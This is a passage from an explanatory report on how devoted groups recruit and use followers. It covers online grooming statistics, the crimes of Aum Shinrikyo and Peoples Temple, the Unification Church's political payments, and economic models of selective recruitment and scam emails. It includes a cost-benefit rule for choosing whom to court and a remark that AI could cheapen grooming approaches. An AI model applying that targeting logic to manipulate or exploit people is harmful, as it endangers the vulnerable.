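Telling a trusted adult matters because an offender depends on the child's silence. Just over half (53%) of the children in England and Wales who had received unwanted sexual messages had told someone. NEN's *Childline counselling sessions about online child sexual abuse jump* reports that many of the children who contacted Childline, a British helpline, about such abuse asked for help telling an adult. In the Swedish study, the 32 students who had felt pressed or coerced rated their parents as less caring than other students rated theirs, and two-thirds had suffered physical abuse. The study can't show whether these problems came before the coercion, but it suggests that some of the children most at risk have no safe parent to tell and need a teacher, doctor or helpline instead.

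A child can stop replying immediately and let an adult take over. Medienanstalt Hessen's *Medienwissen für Eltern* (2026), a German guide for parents, recommends that the adult secure the evidence, report the incident to the service, and block the account only after speaking to the police. Even an approach that the child ignored is worth reporting, because the same person may be contacting other children. Under German law, according to Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Factsheet Cybergrooming 2025* (2025), trying to contact a child under 14 for sexual purposes is a crime even if the attempt fails.

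These measures leave much of the work to children, so many researchers want services to prevent more of the contact. Salter and his co-authors argue for "safety by design", meaning that companies build protection into their services from the start, and for laws that require this. The Internet Watch Foundation wants phones to block nude images for teenagers. The case for such measures is strong in principle, because a design change protects children who would never tell anyone, but there is still little evidence on how well each one works. Salter and his co-authors found more offending among men in the United States, where regulation is lightest, than in Australia or the UK. The UK's Online Safety Act can't explain this difference, because they surveyed the men in 2022 and the Act passed in 2023.

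### Few responses, many victims

Barker's 10% and the one in six children who gave in to pressure for images are only roughly comparable, because her workshop guests had agreed to come, whereas children who receive a stranger's message have not agreed to any contact. The evidence shows only that most approaches fail in both cases.

The main difference is how much effort a failed approach wastes. The Mormon missionaries in Brazil taught for at least 45 hours per convert, which kept the number of converts low. Someone sending an unwanted message spends seconds on it and loses almost nothing if the child ignores it. AI systems could reduce that effort further. Even a low success rate can therefore mean many victims. In the American survey, 1.6% provided an image under pressure, which would be 160,000 children in a country with 10 million teenagers.

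## How much could Aum Shinrikyo and Peoples Temple do with their followers?

A group that keeps only a few of the people it meets may still gather hundreds or thousands who will do nearly anything it asks. If 1,000 full-time members each work 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, they supply three million hours a year, about as many as 1,700 ordinary employees would. The group pays only for their food and lodging, and many members also hand over their savings.

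Aum Shinrikyo and Peoples Temple show how hard it can be for a group to turn power over its followers into power over anyone else. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that mixed yoga and Buddhism with prophecies of the end of the world, tried to win an election and later tried to kill huge numbers of people. Peoples Temple, an American church, helped to elect a mayor of San Francisco. Most of the members who followed its leader to South America died there.

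### From a yoga studio to 10,000 members

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened a small yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. The most detailed account of what he and his followers did next is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former Aum leaders in prison, some of them on death row. The prison limited each interview to an hour and banned recordings, and the head of one weapons programme refused to talk, so the study depends a good deal on what a few convicted men remembered.

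The table's figures up to 1989 come from the study. The 1995 membership figure comes from *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, an essay about that research by Bleek, who had worked on the study's early stages. The 1995 figure for renunciates is the range given in most accounts.

| | Members in Japan | Full-time renunciates |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,300 in July | 30 at the end of the year |
| 1988 | About 2,300 in the summer | 117 at the end of the year |
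| 1989 | About 4,000 at the end of the year | 390 at the end of the year |
| 1995 | About 10,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 |

Renunciates broke with their families and friends and gave Aum everything they owned. Asahara said he needed at least 30,000 of them to prevent the apocalypse. In 1989 he had little more than 1% of that number, up from three renunciates at the end of 1986.

Aum also had a large nominal following in Russia. *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013), a blog's copy of a statement by US Senate staff, puts worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000. If 10,000 of these members lived in Japan, at least 30,000 lived elsewhere. Most accounts place the majority of those in Russia, where Aum broadcast on the radio and held large meetings after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many had probably done little more than sign up at a lecture. CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo*, a profile by an American foreign policy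 institute, gives a later total of 1,500 members, about 300 of them in Russia.

Estimates of Aum's wealth are just as imprecise. *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, puts Aum's assets at between $300 million and $1 billion. The money came from members' savings, tax-exempt businesses where members worked, and fraud and extortion. The upper figure seems too high, or at least the assets seem to have been hard to turn into cash, because the bankruptcy administrator could not compensate Aum's victims in full.

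Aum did have educated recruits. Danzig and colleagues profile six men who led its scientific work. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Fumihiro Joyu left a job at Japan's space agency after a month to become a renunciate, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor. Murai and at least one other of the six came to Aum through its publications rather than through a friend, so even people who gave up careers to join did not all come through personal ties.

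### 1,783 votes

In July 1989 Asahara announced that Aum would run for parliament. It founded a party and put up 25 candidates, including Asahara and most of the other leaders. Members campaigned with balloons and stuffed toys. Asahara confidently predicted victory, but he had also decided that defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with destroying society, so he could fit either result into his beliefs.

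In the February 1990 election, all 25 Aum candidates lost. Asahara received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes in his district, or 0.4%. More devotion from his followers would not have helped him much, because even if all 4,000 members had lived in his district and voted for him, he would have had less than 1% of the vote. He needed votes from outsiders, and a weekly magazine had recently run a seven-part series on Aum's treatment of its members and their families.

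The campaign cost about $7 million, or about $280,000 per candidate, which for a time threatened Aum's finances. Aum also lost members. Many renunciates had left their communes to canvass, and once they were back among ordinary people they quit and returned to their old lives. One of the leaders, Kazuaki Okazaki, ran off with $1.5 million and later demanded part of it in exchange for his silence.

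Aum had done much better with a smaller political effort. In April 1989 it applied to the Tokyo government for legal status as a religion, which would bring tax advantages and some protection from state interference. Officials refused at first because parents had complained that Aum had taken in their under-age children. Members then crowded round officials, sent letters of protest, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor. The officials gave in that August. A few hundred people with plenty of free time were much more likely to wear down one government office than to outvote the rest of a city.

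### Killings before the election

Aum's leaders had already killed four people before the group's election defeat in 1990, which is often described as the moment it became violent. Bleek suggests that the election instead pushed them from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it.

Aum's crimes began after a member accidentally drowned during a religious exercise in September 1988, just as the group was preparing to seek legal status. Asahara asked his senior followers what to do, making it fairly clear that he wanted to hide the death, and they burned the body. Early the next year, a friend of the dead man who had seen what happened decided to leave. Asahara sent five men to ask whether he still intended to go. When he said he did, they killed him on Asahara's orders. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with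 his wife and one-year-old son.

One of the men involved later testified that Asahara always gave such tasks to several people at once. Each knew that the others were watching him, and each assumed that somebody would speak up if they were doing something wrong. Bleek points out that taking part also made it harder to leave, because anyone who went to the police would have to confess.

Nakagawa, the doctor, became depressed after the Sakamoto murders. Asahara had him shut in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played 24 hours a day for a month. Nakagawa told Danzig's team that he came out trusting Asahara more. When they asked whether any of Aum's later violence had troubled him, he replied that unfortunately it had not. He was recalling his state of mind some 20 years later, but his account fits his conduct, since he went on to help with Aum's weapons.

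Ordinary members knew little or nothing about the murders. In April 1990, two months after the election, Asahara told members that a three-day seminar on a southern island would save them from a coming disaster. About 1,000 people came, and many of them became renunciates there. At the same time, Aum's leaders were secretly trying to cause a disaster, but their attack failed so completely that nobody outside Aum noticed it.

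### The attack on the Tokyo subway

On 20 March 1995, five of Asahara's followers released sarin, a nerve gas, on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Sakurai, a scholar of religion at Hokkaido University, counts 12 dead and 5,500 injured, many of them slightly. Danzig and colleagues count 13 dead and about 6,000 treated in hospital. The death tolls differ partly because some victims died of their injuries much later. An earlier sarin attack, in Matsumoto in June 1994, had killed seven people.

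Sakurai describes the 1995 attack as an attempt to obstruct the police, who suspected Aum of the Matsumoto killings. The attack did not stop them from raiding Aum's buildings two days later and arresting Asahara in May. In 2004 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to death for 13 crimes in which 27 people had died, and Japan executed him and 12 of his followers in 2018. Aum tried to kill more often than the convictions show. Kito notes that prosecutors charged nobody over a 1993 attempt to kill local residents at random, because it had failed.

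Even so, Aum's leaders achieved far less than they wanted. They hoped to bring on the end of the world, and they had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and about five years to work on it.

One reason is that very few followers worked on the plan. According to Bleek, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, while others helped, often without knowing what they were helping with. A dozen is about one in 800 of Aum's Japanese members. Danzig and colleagues found that keeping the work within this group protected the secret but cut the leaders off from skills they needed. Every extra expert would have been another person who might go to the police. A bigger following gave Asahara more money and a wider choice of lieutenants, but he still could not bring in more experts without risking exposure.

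Asahara's experts often lacked practical experience. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's release, Danzig stresses that some laboratory work requires a hands-on skill that people can't learn from instructions. A degree in a related subject doesn't provide it either. Aum's biological weapons programme seems never to have killed anyone.

Obedience made matters worse because, although Asahara could start and fund a project without anyone objecting, he and his deputies had no good way to judge whether it was working. CNAS's account describes subordinates exaggerating their progress to please him. Reporting a failure was much more dangerous than in an ordinary company, since Aum's leaders isolated or killed people who disagreed with them. Nobody restrained Asahara's enthusiasms either, and members travelled to an archive in Serbia to look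 for the secret of a machine that could cause earthquakes.

Police pressure disrupted Aum's weapons work even when the police did not know about it. In autumn 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The leadership took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the group's weapons facilities. But the police were slow to follow up other signs of trouble. After neighbours complained of a foul smell in 1993, they collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

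Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort from Aum's failures. Aum kept trying after each one, and Nakagawa believed it would have managed large-scale production within a few more years. The police raids ended the work before anyone could find out whether he was right. Bleek adds that another group might be more competent.

Aum Shinrikyo lost most of its followers after the arrests. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* reports that 80 to 90% of members left after the attack.

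### Peoples Temple in San Francisco

Peoples Temple had fewer followers than Aum and much less money, but for a couple of years it had far more influence over people outside it. Jim Jones founded it in Indianapolis in the 1950s and moved it to California in 1965. In the early 1970s it expanded into San Francisco and Los Angeles. It claimed as many as 20,000 members, but later estimates mostly put the peak at 3,000 to 5,000, and some of those people probably did little more than attend services.

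The Temple attracted people partly by welcoming Black and white members equally, as Greiser notes, at a time when most American churches were segregated in practice. It also looked after them. Members ran homes for old people and foster children, served free meals, helped drug users quit, and dealt with courts and welfare offices for people who could not. In return, many committed members gave the Temple their wages or pensions and lived in shared housing. A widow who moved into a Temple home might have been better fed and less lonely than before, but she would have had little to live on if she left.

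These members were useful to politicians because they turned up when Jones told them to. In 1975 they canvassed for George Moscone, a Democrat running for mayor of San Francisco, who won the run-off by fewer than 5,000 votes out of about 200,000. For 200 volunteers to have made the whole difference, each would have had to bring out roughly 20 to 25 extra Moscone voters, which is a lot but not absurd for people who would canvass all day for weeks. Jones was happy for people to think the Temple had elected Moscone, but trade unions and many other groups had also worked for him, and in an election that close each of them could say he would have lost without it. Former members later alleged that the Temple had also brought in people from outside the city to vote illegally, but investigators never established whether this was true.

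Jones's influence depended on politicians believing he could deliver votes. In 1976 Moscone appointed him to the commission that ran the city's public housing, and he soon became its chairman. The district attorney, whom the Temple had also supported, hired its lawyer as a prosecutor. Temple members filled seats at a campaign event for Rosalynn Carter, whose husband was running for president, and Jones met her privately. That September the governor of California and other leading Democrats attended a dinner in his honour.

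Aum spent millions of dollars campaigning for Asahara and gained almost nothing. Jones had fewer followers, but he used them to help a candidate whom half the city already supported. A few hundred reliable volunteers can't make an unpopular candidate popular, but they can make a difference in a close race between two popular ones.

### The move to Guyana

Jones's friends in office could not protect him from former members' accusations. In the summer of 1977, the magazine *New West* prepared an article in which former members described beatings, faked healings and pressure to hand over property. Moscone declined to open an investigation, so the Temple's connections gained it some time. But Jones left for Guyana shortly before the article appeared, and gave up his post on the housing commission.

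The Temple had leased land in the Guyanese jungle some years earlier, and a few dozen members had been clearing it for a farming settlement, Jonestown. Hundreds more now followed Jones there, and about 1,000 people were living in Guyana by late 1978. Jones's control over his members grew while he was losing his influence over everyone else. A member who had doubts in San Francisco could take a bus to her sister's house, but in Jonestown she was thousands of miles from home, the leaders held her passport, and the nearest town was a long way off through the forest.

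In November 1978 Leo Ryan, a US congressman, visited Jonestown with journalists and members' relatives to find out whether people were being held against their will. About 15 residents asked to leave with him. On 18 November gunmen from the Temple killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the departing members at a nearby airstrip. Hours later Jones told the assembled residents that they should all die. At the settlement, 909 people died, including Jones, nearly all from poison. Four more members died in Georgetown, the capital, bringing the total to 918.

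Barker reports, in a review kept in San Diego State University's Jonestown archive, that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and another 200 were over 65. Adults gave the poison to the babies and children first. About a third of the victims were too young to choose, so their deaths show how much power the adults had over them, not how devoted they were. It is also uncertain how many of the adults chose freely. The community had rehearsed a mass suicide several times, so some may have thought at first that this was another drill. Armed guards surrounded the meeting place, and parents who had just seen their children die may not have wanted to go on living.

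Whatever mix of belief, fear and grief made people obey, Peoples Temple used this power almost entirely against its own members. It killed five people at the airstrip, four of them outsiders, and more than 900 of its members.

### Gifts from the Unification Church

The Unification Church, which recruited through dinners and weekend workshops in the West, sought influence more quietly in Japan and South Korea by cultivating politicians who already held power.

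The church's links with ruling-party politicians attracted little attention in Japan until a man with a grudge against the church shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022. RYT9's *ศาลฎีกาญี่ปุ่นยืนคำสั่งยุบ "โบสถ์แห่งความสามัคคี*, a Thai report that draws on the Japanese news agency Kyodo, describes the close scrutiny that followed. The party's own survey that September found that 179 of its 379 members of parliament had dealt with the church or its affiliates. Many had only sent a message or attended an event, but some had accepted help from its volunteers at elections. Public opinion turned against the church, and despite these connections the government asked the courts to dissolve it over how it had pressed members for donations. The Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal on 22 June 2026. The judges called dissolution necessary and unavoidable, according to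 the Kobe newspaper 神戸新聞's *旧統一教会の解散命令確定 最高裁、特別抗告棄却* (2026). The church loses its legal status and tax advantages in Japan, and liquidators are using its assets to repay donors, but members may still worship together.

In South Korea, a Seoul court sentenced the Unification Church's leader, Han Hak-ja, aged 83, to two years in prison on 31 August 2026. The Korea Times' *Unification Church leader sentenced to 2-year prison term in bribery case* (2026) reports that the court found she had conspired to give 100 million won ($66,400) to a lawmaker, Kweon Seong-dong, two months before his party's candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, won the 2022 presidential election. The court also found that she had taken part in illegal donations of 144 million won to politicians, and in sending a necklace and a Chanel bag to Yoon's wife while asking for favours. It acquitted her of embezzling the money for the donations,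 and dismissed charges over alleged payments to politicians in Nepal and Senegal because they fell outside the special prosecutor's remit.

The Supreme Court had already confirmed Kweon's own two-year sentence in July, and he lost his seat in parliament as a result. That month it also upheld a five-year sentence for Jeon Seong-bae, the shaman who had passed on the gifts, as reported in The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds prison terms for shaman, ex-Unification Church official* (2026).

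Han has appealed, so her sentence is not final. During the appeal the court released her on bail for her health, but sent her back to prison after learning that she had been visiting her usual residence. On 30 November prosecutors again asked for 13 years in prison, as 배 (2026), in *[속보] '정교유착' 한학자 통일교 총재에 2심도 징역 13년 구형* reports. The appeal judges plan to rule on 24 December, according to the Korean news report *‘통일교 정교유착’ 한학자 항소심, 내달 24일 선고...1심 총 징역 2년* (이, 2026).

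The gifts were worth a little over 80 million won, bringing the total for payments and gifts to roughly 325 million won, or about $215,000. Aum spent more than 30 times as much on its election campaign and won no seats. The Seoul court held that the crimes were serious whether or not anyone granted the church's requests, so the verdict is evidence that the church reached people close to the president, but not that it changed what the government did.

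### What devotion could and couldn't do

The table compares the three groups. The figures are estimates, and the membership numbers are especially uncertain.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Peoples Temple | Unification Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | About 10,000 in Japan, over 1,000 of them full-time | 3,000 to 5,000 at its peak, about 1,000 in Guyana | Probably tens of thousands in Japan, where it claimed far more |
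| Money | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars | More than $7 million in bank accounts at the end | Large donations, many from Japanese members |
| Useful skills | Scientists and a doctor with little relevant practice | Organising, care work, canvassing | Fundraising and long experience with politicians |
| What it hid | Murders and weapons, even from most members | Beatings and financial pressure | Payments and gifts to politicians |
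| Access to officials | Won legal status by protest, but no seats | A city commission and meetings with leading Democrats | Links with ruling-party politicians in two countries |

Aum was richer than Peoples Temple and had more followers, yet no mayor owed Asahara a favour, so money and numbers alone don't explain which group had more influence. The difference seems to be whether a group's plans could succeed through its members' hard work. Members could canvass, care for the old, raise money and besiege an office, and anyone could see whether they had done it. But working harder couldn't make strangers vote for Asahara, and it did little to make up for missing expertise when nobody dared to report a mistake.

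Secrecy caused problems for all three groups in different ways. Aum's leaders could not ask experts for help. When Jones's secrets began to come out, he had to move his followers to the jungle, away from the city where they had been useful. The Unification Church could keep its relationships with politicians only while the public paid little attention to those relationships.

With hundreds or thousands of followers, Aum and Peoples Temple ran businesses and settlements, got their leaders appointments and meetings, and caused many deaths. Neither group won elected office for itself or took lasting control of any place it had not built. Around a dozen active perpetrators in Aum killed dozens of people, so an organisation does not need thousands of devoted members to do terrible harm. The easiest victims for leaders to reach were usually their own followers.

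### Famous groups are not typical groups

All three groups are famous because of what happened to them or around them, so they are a poor guide to what a devoted following usually does. A commune of 60 people that breaks up after four years leaves few records. Greiser lists the belief that cults always have massive followings and rich leaders as a common stereotype.

A single case can shape expectations for decades. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, writes that Aum remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers long after 1995. Jonestown had a similar effect on public opinion. Barker cites a poll in which 98% of Americans had heard of it within weeks. Two months after the deaths, researchers included an invented cult in a survey in Washington. One respondent in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disliked it.

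Dangerous groups can be hard to recognize before they become notorious. According to Barker, the literature of the American anti-cult movement did not feature Peoples Temple at all before 1978. Its leader was dining with the governor in that period, and the movement had overlooked the group that would become the most notorious.

Nobody can say how often a devoted following becomes dangerous, because there seems to be no full list of new movements. Most movements probably do nothing that newspapers report.

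## Do low conversion rates show a limit on persuasion or a choice to be selective?

Asahara recruited far fewer full-time followers than he wanted. Nearly everyone else in Japan might have refused him no matter what Aum did, or Aum might have won over many more people by spending more time on them. Either could also explain the low conversion rates of the Unification Church's workshops and Mormon missionaries' doorstep calls.

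The two explanations differ on how a person's chance of joining changes as skilled, friendly members spend more hours on them. If persuasion has a ceiling, the chance stays close to zero for most people, whether members spend ten hours or a thousand. If groups are being selective, the chance would keep rising for many people, but the group stops early, perhaps because the extra recruits would not be worth the time or because half-hearted members would do more harm than good.

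The limit on persuasion also depends on what the group asks for. A woman who would never give the group her house might happily come to dinner every month for years, so far fewer people may be open to total conversion than to friendly agreement.

### Why a church might want fewer members

The economist Laurence Iannaccone, who studied the Jehovah's Witnesses with Stark, made the best-known case for selectivity in two articles from 1992 and 1994. He started from the fact that church members produce most of what they enjoy at church. The singing, for example, is better when the pews are full and everyone joins in. This tempts some people to free-ride, enjoying what others produce while giving little themselves. A church can't easily identify these free riders, because the effort someone puts into prayer or friendship is hard to measure. But it can ban alcohol or require unusual clothes, and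 anyone can see who complies.

A made-up example shows how such rules could help a church. Suppose it has 60 keen members who each give ten hours a week and 40 half-hearted members who each give one, so the average is 6.4 hours. Suppose also that belonging is worth one point to each member for every hour the average member gives. The church then bans drinking and most outside clubs. The ban takes away two points from a keen member, who spends most evenings at church anyway, but 12 from a half-hearted member, who would lose most of his social life. Belonging can't be worth more than ten points, so the half-hearted members leave. The church loses 40% of its members but only 6% of its labour, and the average rises to ten hours. Each keen member now gets eight points after losing two to the ban, compared with 6.4 before.

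Under strict rules, people must "participate fully or not at all", a phrase of Iannaccone's quoted in *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Wright, 2008). Members who can't go to bars or join other clubs also have more time for the church. Stark and Iannaccone add that strictness drives out the people most inclined to question authority, so a fairly high rate of defection can be good for a group. Between 1990 and 1994, Jehovah's Witnesses baptised about 1.25 million people but gained only about 850,000 active members.

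If Iannaccone is right, a strict group's low conversion rate is partly its own choice. The invented church could have kept its 40 half-hearted members by dropping the ban.

### Tests and criticisms of the theory

The theory predicts that strict churches will get more from each member, and they generally do. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, reports American survey data from the late 1980s in which members of strict churches gave 3.4% of their income, compared with 2.2% in less strict ones. The Witnesses were an exception at 2.0%, less than the Presbyterians gave, but the data included only 29 of them, and their movement mainly asks for time. Members of strict churches also rated their churches higher for meeting their spiritual needs. However, people who disliked a strict church had probably left it before they could be surveyed.

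Surveys like these can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of attracting people who like rules. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tried to do so in a laboratory by letting participants join a group whose members lost part of their private earnings and got only like-minded company in return. More than half of the people the researchers had identified as cooperators joined, and nearly all the non-cooperators refused. The cooperators who made the sacrifice then greatly increased their group's output. So a pointless cost can separate cooperators from non-cooperators even in a group with no doctrine.

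In *The Debate*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that this is a theory of group membership rather than of religion, since almost all of it applies equally well to fraternities, chess clubs and football teams. That breadth is useful for studying high-demand groups, many of which aren't religious, but it makes one earlier finding harder to explain. If demanding rules help any group by screening out free riders, they should have helped secular communes last, but they didn't among the nineteenth-century communes that Sosis and Bressler studied.

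McBride's own, more serious criticism is that strict churches tolerate many free riders and even pursue them. A Mormon bishop who knows that someone contributes little will send members to visit and befriend that person, which takes up some of the other members' time. About eight million Jehovah's Witnesses preach each month, and a similar number of people attend their meetings without preaching. McBride explains this tolerance as investment. People learn to value a religion by taking part in it, so a church that admitted only committed people would eventually run out of them. On this account, strict rules mainly deter people who would never have become committed. The Amish and Hasidic Jews are more selective and invest in hardly anyone but their own children.

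Critics and supporters have mostly argued about how strictness affects a church's members. None of their tests measured how many outsiders a strict church could have turned into committed members by spending more time on them, so they don't show whether people who rejected the rules would have accepted them after a year of friendship.

### Why a fraudster might want fewer replies

Email fraudsters have a simpler reason to be selective, because they want money and don't care how committed anyone is. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why scammers who could claim to be from anywhere choose a country that many readers associate with fraud. On one website that collects them, 51% of the scam emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

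Herley argues that the first email takes almost no effort to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence. Someone who writes back for three weeks, becomes suspicious and never pays wastes more of the fraudster's time than someone who deletes the email. An absurd story about stolen millions puts off most sceptics before they take up any of that time. Herley thinks a more plausible email would almost certainly bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but less profit.

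The reasoning gives a rule for anyone who has to decide whom to court. Let P be the chance that a person joins or pays, C the cost of courting them, and V the value of a success. On average, courting them brings in

P × V − C,

which is more than zero only if

P > C ÷ V.

So a recruiter should court a person only if the chance of success exceeds the cost of courting divided by the value of a recruit. Herley states the same rule using G, the gain from a success after subtracting the cost. His condition is P × G > (1 − P) × C, which rearranges to P > C ÷ (G + C), and G + C equals V. If one person in 100 would pay, pursuing everyone makes sense only if the net gain from each success is more than 99 times the cost of courting one person.

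Recruiters can't see P and have to guess it, which makes scarce recruits even harder to find. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings a net gain of nine times the cost, and the fraudster is fairly good at telling likely victims from unlikely ones. When one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy pursues about 82% of the potential victims. When one in 100 is, it pursues only 34% of them, because too many of the people who look promising would be a waste of time. A tenfold fall in the number of potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold. The fraudster also needs many successes to learn what a likely victim looks like, which is hard when victims are rare. A group recruiting from an uninterested public may likewise win so few people that the public seems even more resistant than it is.

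Herley's explanation of the emails remains unproven. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he had no data on which emails succeed. Novices might send most of the Nigerian emails and earn little, while more skilled fraudsters make their money from better stories. The rule follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on his explanation.

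Some high-demand groups screen out sceptics early, as Herley would expect, but others don't. The young man in Victoria who asked Gloria to choose an emoji was screening with little effort. The early Unification Church, however, hid its name, which let sceptics through to the stage that took the most effort, a weekend with a companion for each guest. That makes sense only if the church thought friendship would win over a fair number of people who would have walked away if they had known the name.

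### Who is worth 50 hours?

In an invented example, a group can approach 100,000 people. Of these, 1,000 have a 20% chance of joining if members court them, 9,000 have a 2% chance, and 90,000 have a 0.1% chance. Members can tell how likely each person is to join. A recruit is worth 1,000 hours of work to the group.

If courting takes 50 hours per person, the rule is to ignore anyone whose chance is below 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The table shows what happens as courting takes less time.

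| Hours per person | Lowest chance worth courting | People courted | Recruits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 380 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 100,000 | 470 | 0.47% |

The group spends 50,000 hours in every row. When it spends less time courting each person, its success rate falls to about a fortieth of what it was, but the number of recruits more than doubles. An outsider who saw only the success rates would think the group had become much worse at recruiting.

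The total couldn't rise above 470 even if courting took no time or money, because the group would already be courting everyone. The group in the first row has 200 recruits rather than 470 because it is selective, but it could never have 100,000 because people's susceptibility is limited.

The example assumes that each person's chance of joining stays the same as courting takes less time. If half an hour builds less friendship than 50 hours did, the chances would fall too. They might also rise with more effort. If five hours of attention could raise the chance for each of the 90,000 from 0.1% to 2%, they would provide 1,800 recruits instead of 90, and the group could have 2,180 in all. The two explanations differ mainly on whether extra hours can raise people's chances in this way.

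Iannaccone's argument fits the same rule, because a recruit can have negative value. Suppose each of the 90 recruits from the least interested group would take up 100 more hours of other members' time than they gave. A group that could court them with no effort would still leave them alone and stop at 380. Making courting easier therefore weakens Herley's reason for being selective, but not Iannaccone's.

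### Groups that wanted everyone

When a group wants mass membership and fails to get it, that failure counts against Iannaccone's explanation, because the group did not choose to stay small. A shortage of time could still explain the failure.

Aum's election campaign is one of the clearest pieces of evidence for a limit on persuasion, at least for a group with its reputation and methods. Aum had no reason to be selective, since a half-hearted voter counts as much as a devoted one, yet hardly anyone outside the group voted for Asahara. But few voters can have had weeks of personal attention, so the result is weak evidence about whether friendship could have persuaded them.

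Jehovah's Witnesses are a better test because they call on nearly everyone and record the hours they spend doing it. In 1994 they reported about 1.1 billion hours of missionary work. Stark and Iannaccone calculate that each baptism took about 3,300 hours, and that an average member preached for about 20 hours a month. At that rate, a new member would need almost 14 years to preach for as many hours as one baptism took. Since many of those baptised were probably members' children, converting an outsider must have taken even longer.

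A group that rationed its effort by the cost-value rule would not work this way unless it placed an enormous value on each convert. The Witnesses' low success rate on doorsteps is therefore hard to attribute to reluctance to try. It suggests a limit on what short calls can achieve, but it doesn't show what longer contact would achieve, because most householders never let them try it.

Some failures support neither explanation. In 1992 Algeria had 58 active Witnesses, Morocco had 34 and Libya had eight. Seeking converts from Islam was illegal across much of the Muslim world, so these numbers don't measure how people would have responded to missionaries who could work openly.

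### More effort with the same public

The clearest comparisons come from times when a group's recruiting effort changed for reasons unrelated to the public's interest. For example, the Latter-day Saints lowered the minimum age for missionaries in 2012, and in a year and a half the number of missionaries grew from 58,500 to more than 83,000, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. Cumorah, a website on the church's growth, had reported that the average missionary baptised about five converts a year, and had suggested that the surge might noticeably increase conversions.

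According to the Associated Press, the church had 44% more missionaries at the end of 2014 than two years earlier but only 9% more converts that year. The number of converts rose from about 272,000 to 297,000, or roughly one extra convert a year for each extra missionary. If missionaries' time had been the main limit on conversions, each new missionary should have brought in nearly as many converts as the existing ones.

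Scholars mostly blamed the places where the church sent the new missionaries. The Durango Herald reports that many went to parts of North America that already had plenty of Mormons, and quotes the sociologist Ryan Cragun saying this would only "increase how many missionaries aren't converting anybody". The new missionaries might have done better elsewhere, but if this explanation is right, heavily canvassed areas had few people left whom missionaries could win by their usual methods. The missionaries may also have lacked introductions from local members, which sending more missionaries from outside does little to increase. So the surge is good evidence that more strangers knocking on doors would not have won many more people in those areas, but weaker evidence that other methods would also have failed.

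The Witnesses' failed prophecy of 1975 allows a similar comparison over a longer period. Their preaching slumped afterwards and then recovered. In 1984 the average American Witness preached for 177 hours, slightly more than the 174 hours of 1975, and there were about a fifth more Witnesses. Yet they baptised about 36,000 people, compared with 82,000 in 1975, which means they baptised about a third as many people per hour of preaching as in 1975.

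Many people had no doubt hurried to be baptised because they expected the world to end soon, which inflated the earlier figure. Even so, the comparison shows that people's readiness to join can matter more than how hard members work, and that this readiness can change a good deal within ten years. It still limits recruitment at any given time, but recruiters who fail today could do much better after a war or a financial crash.

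### When groups ask for less

If strict demands keep out people who would otherwise join, a group that relaxes them should grow, at least at first. The largest case researchers have measured is the Second Vatican Council (Vatican II), a meeting of Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965. Its reforms were meant to make congregations more inclusive, most famously by letting priests say Mass in languages other than Latin.

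For *Looking Backward* (2025), the economists Robert Barro, Edgard Dewitte and Iannaccone used surveys from 66 countries that asked people how often they went to religious services as children, so an 80-year-old's answer in 1998 could describe the 1920s. Attendance in Catholic countries followed much the same path as elsewhere until 1965, then began to fall faster. The extra decline was about 20 percentage points by 2010, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Data bolsters theory about plunging Catholic Mass attendance* (2025).

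This fits Iannaccone's theory, which predicts that a church that asks less of its members will also offer them less. But the council was an imperfect test of lowering demands. The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley blamed the decline mainly on the pope's refusal to soften the ban on contraception. If he was right, people left because the church stayed strict. Barro told Catholic News Agency (2025) that the study could not rule out another cause at the same time. Most Catholics are born into the church, so the fall in attendance is better evidence about keeping members than about recruiting them.

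Comparisons between churches give mixed evidence on whether stricter groups grow faster. Wright notes that in 2007 the undemanding Episcopal Church lost 4% of its American members, while Pentecostal churches, which are usually stricter, were growing by about 8% a year worldwide. Birth rates and missionary effort also vary, so strictness may not explain the difference. The Immanent Frame's *The stricter the smaller?* (2009) describes a book, *Holy Mavericks*, that rejects the claim that strict religions thrive while lenient ones decline. American megachurches, which have at least 2,000 people at their weekly services, also suggest that asking less can attract more people. They welcome anyone who wants to listen, and McBride reports that only 46% of attendees join the small midweek groups that the churches consider central.

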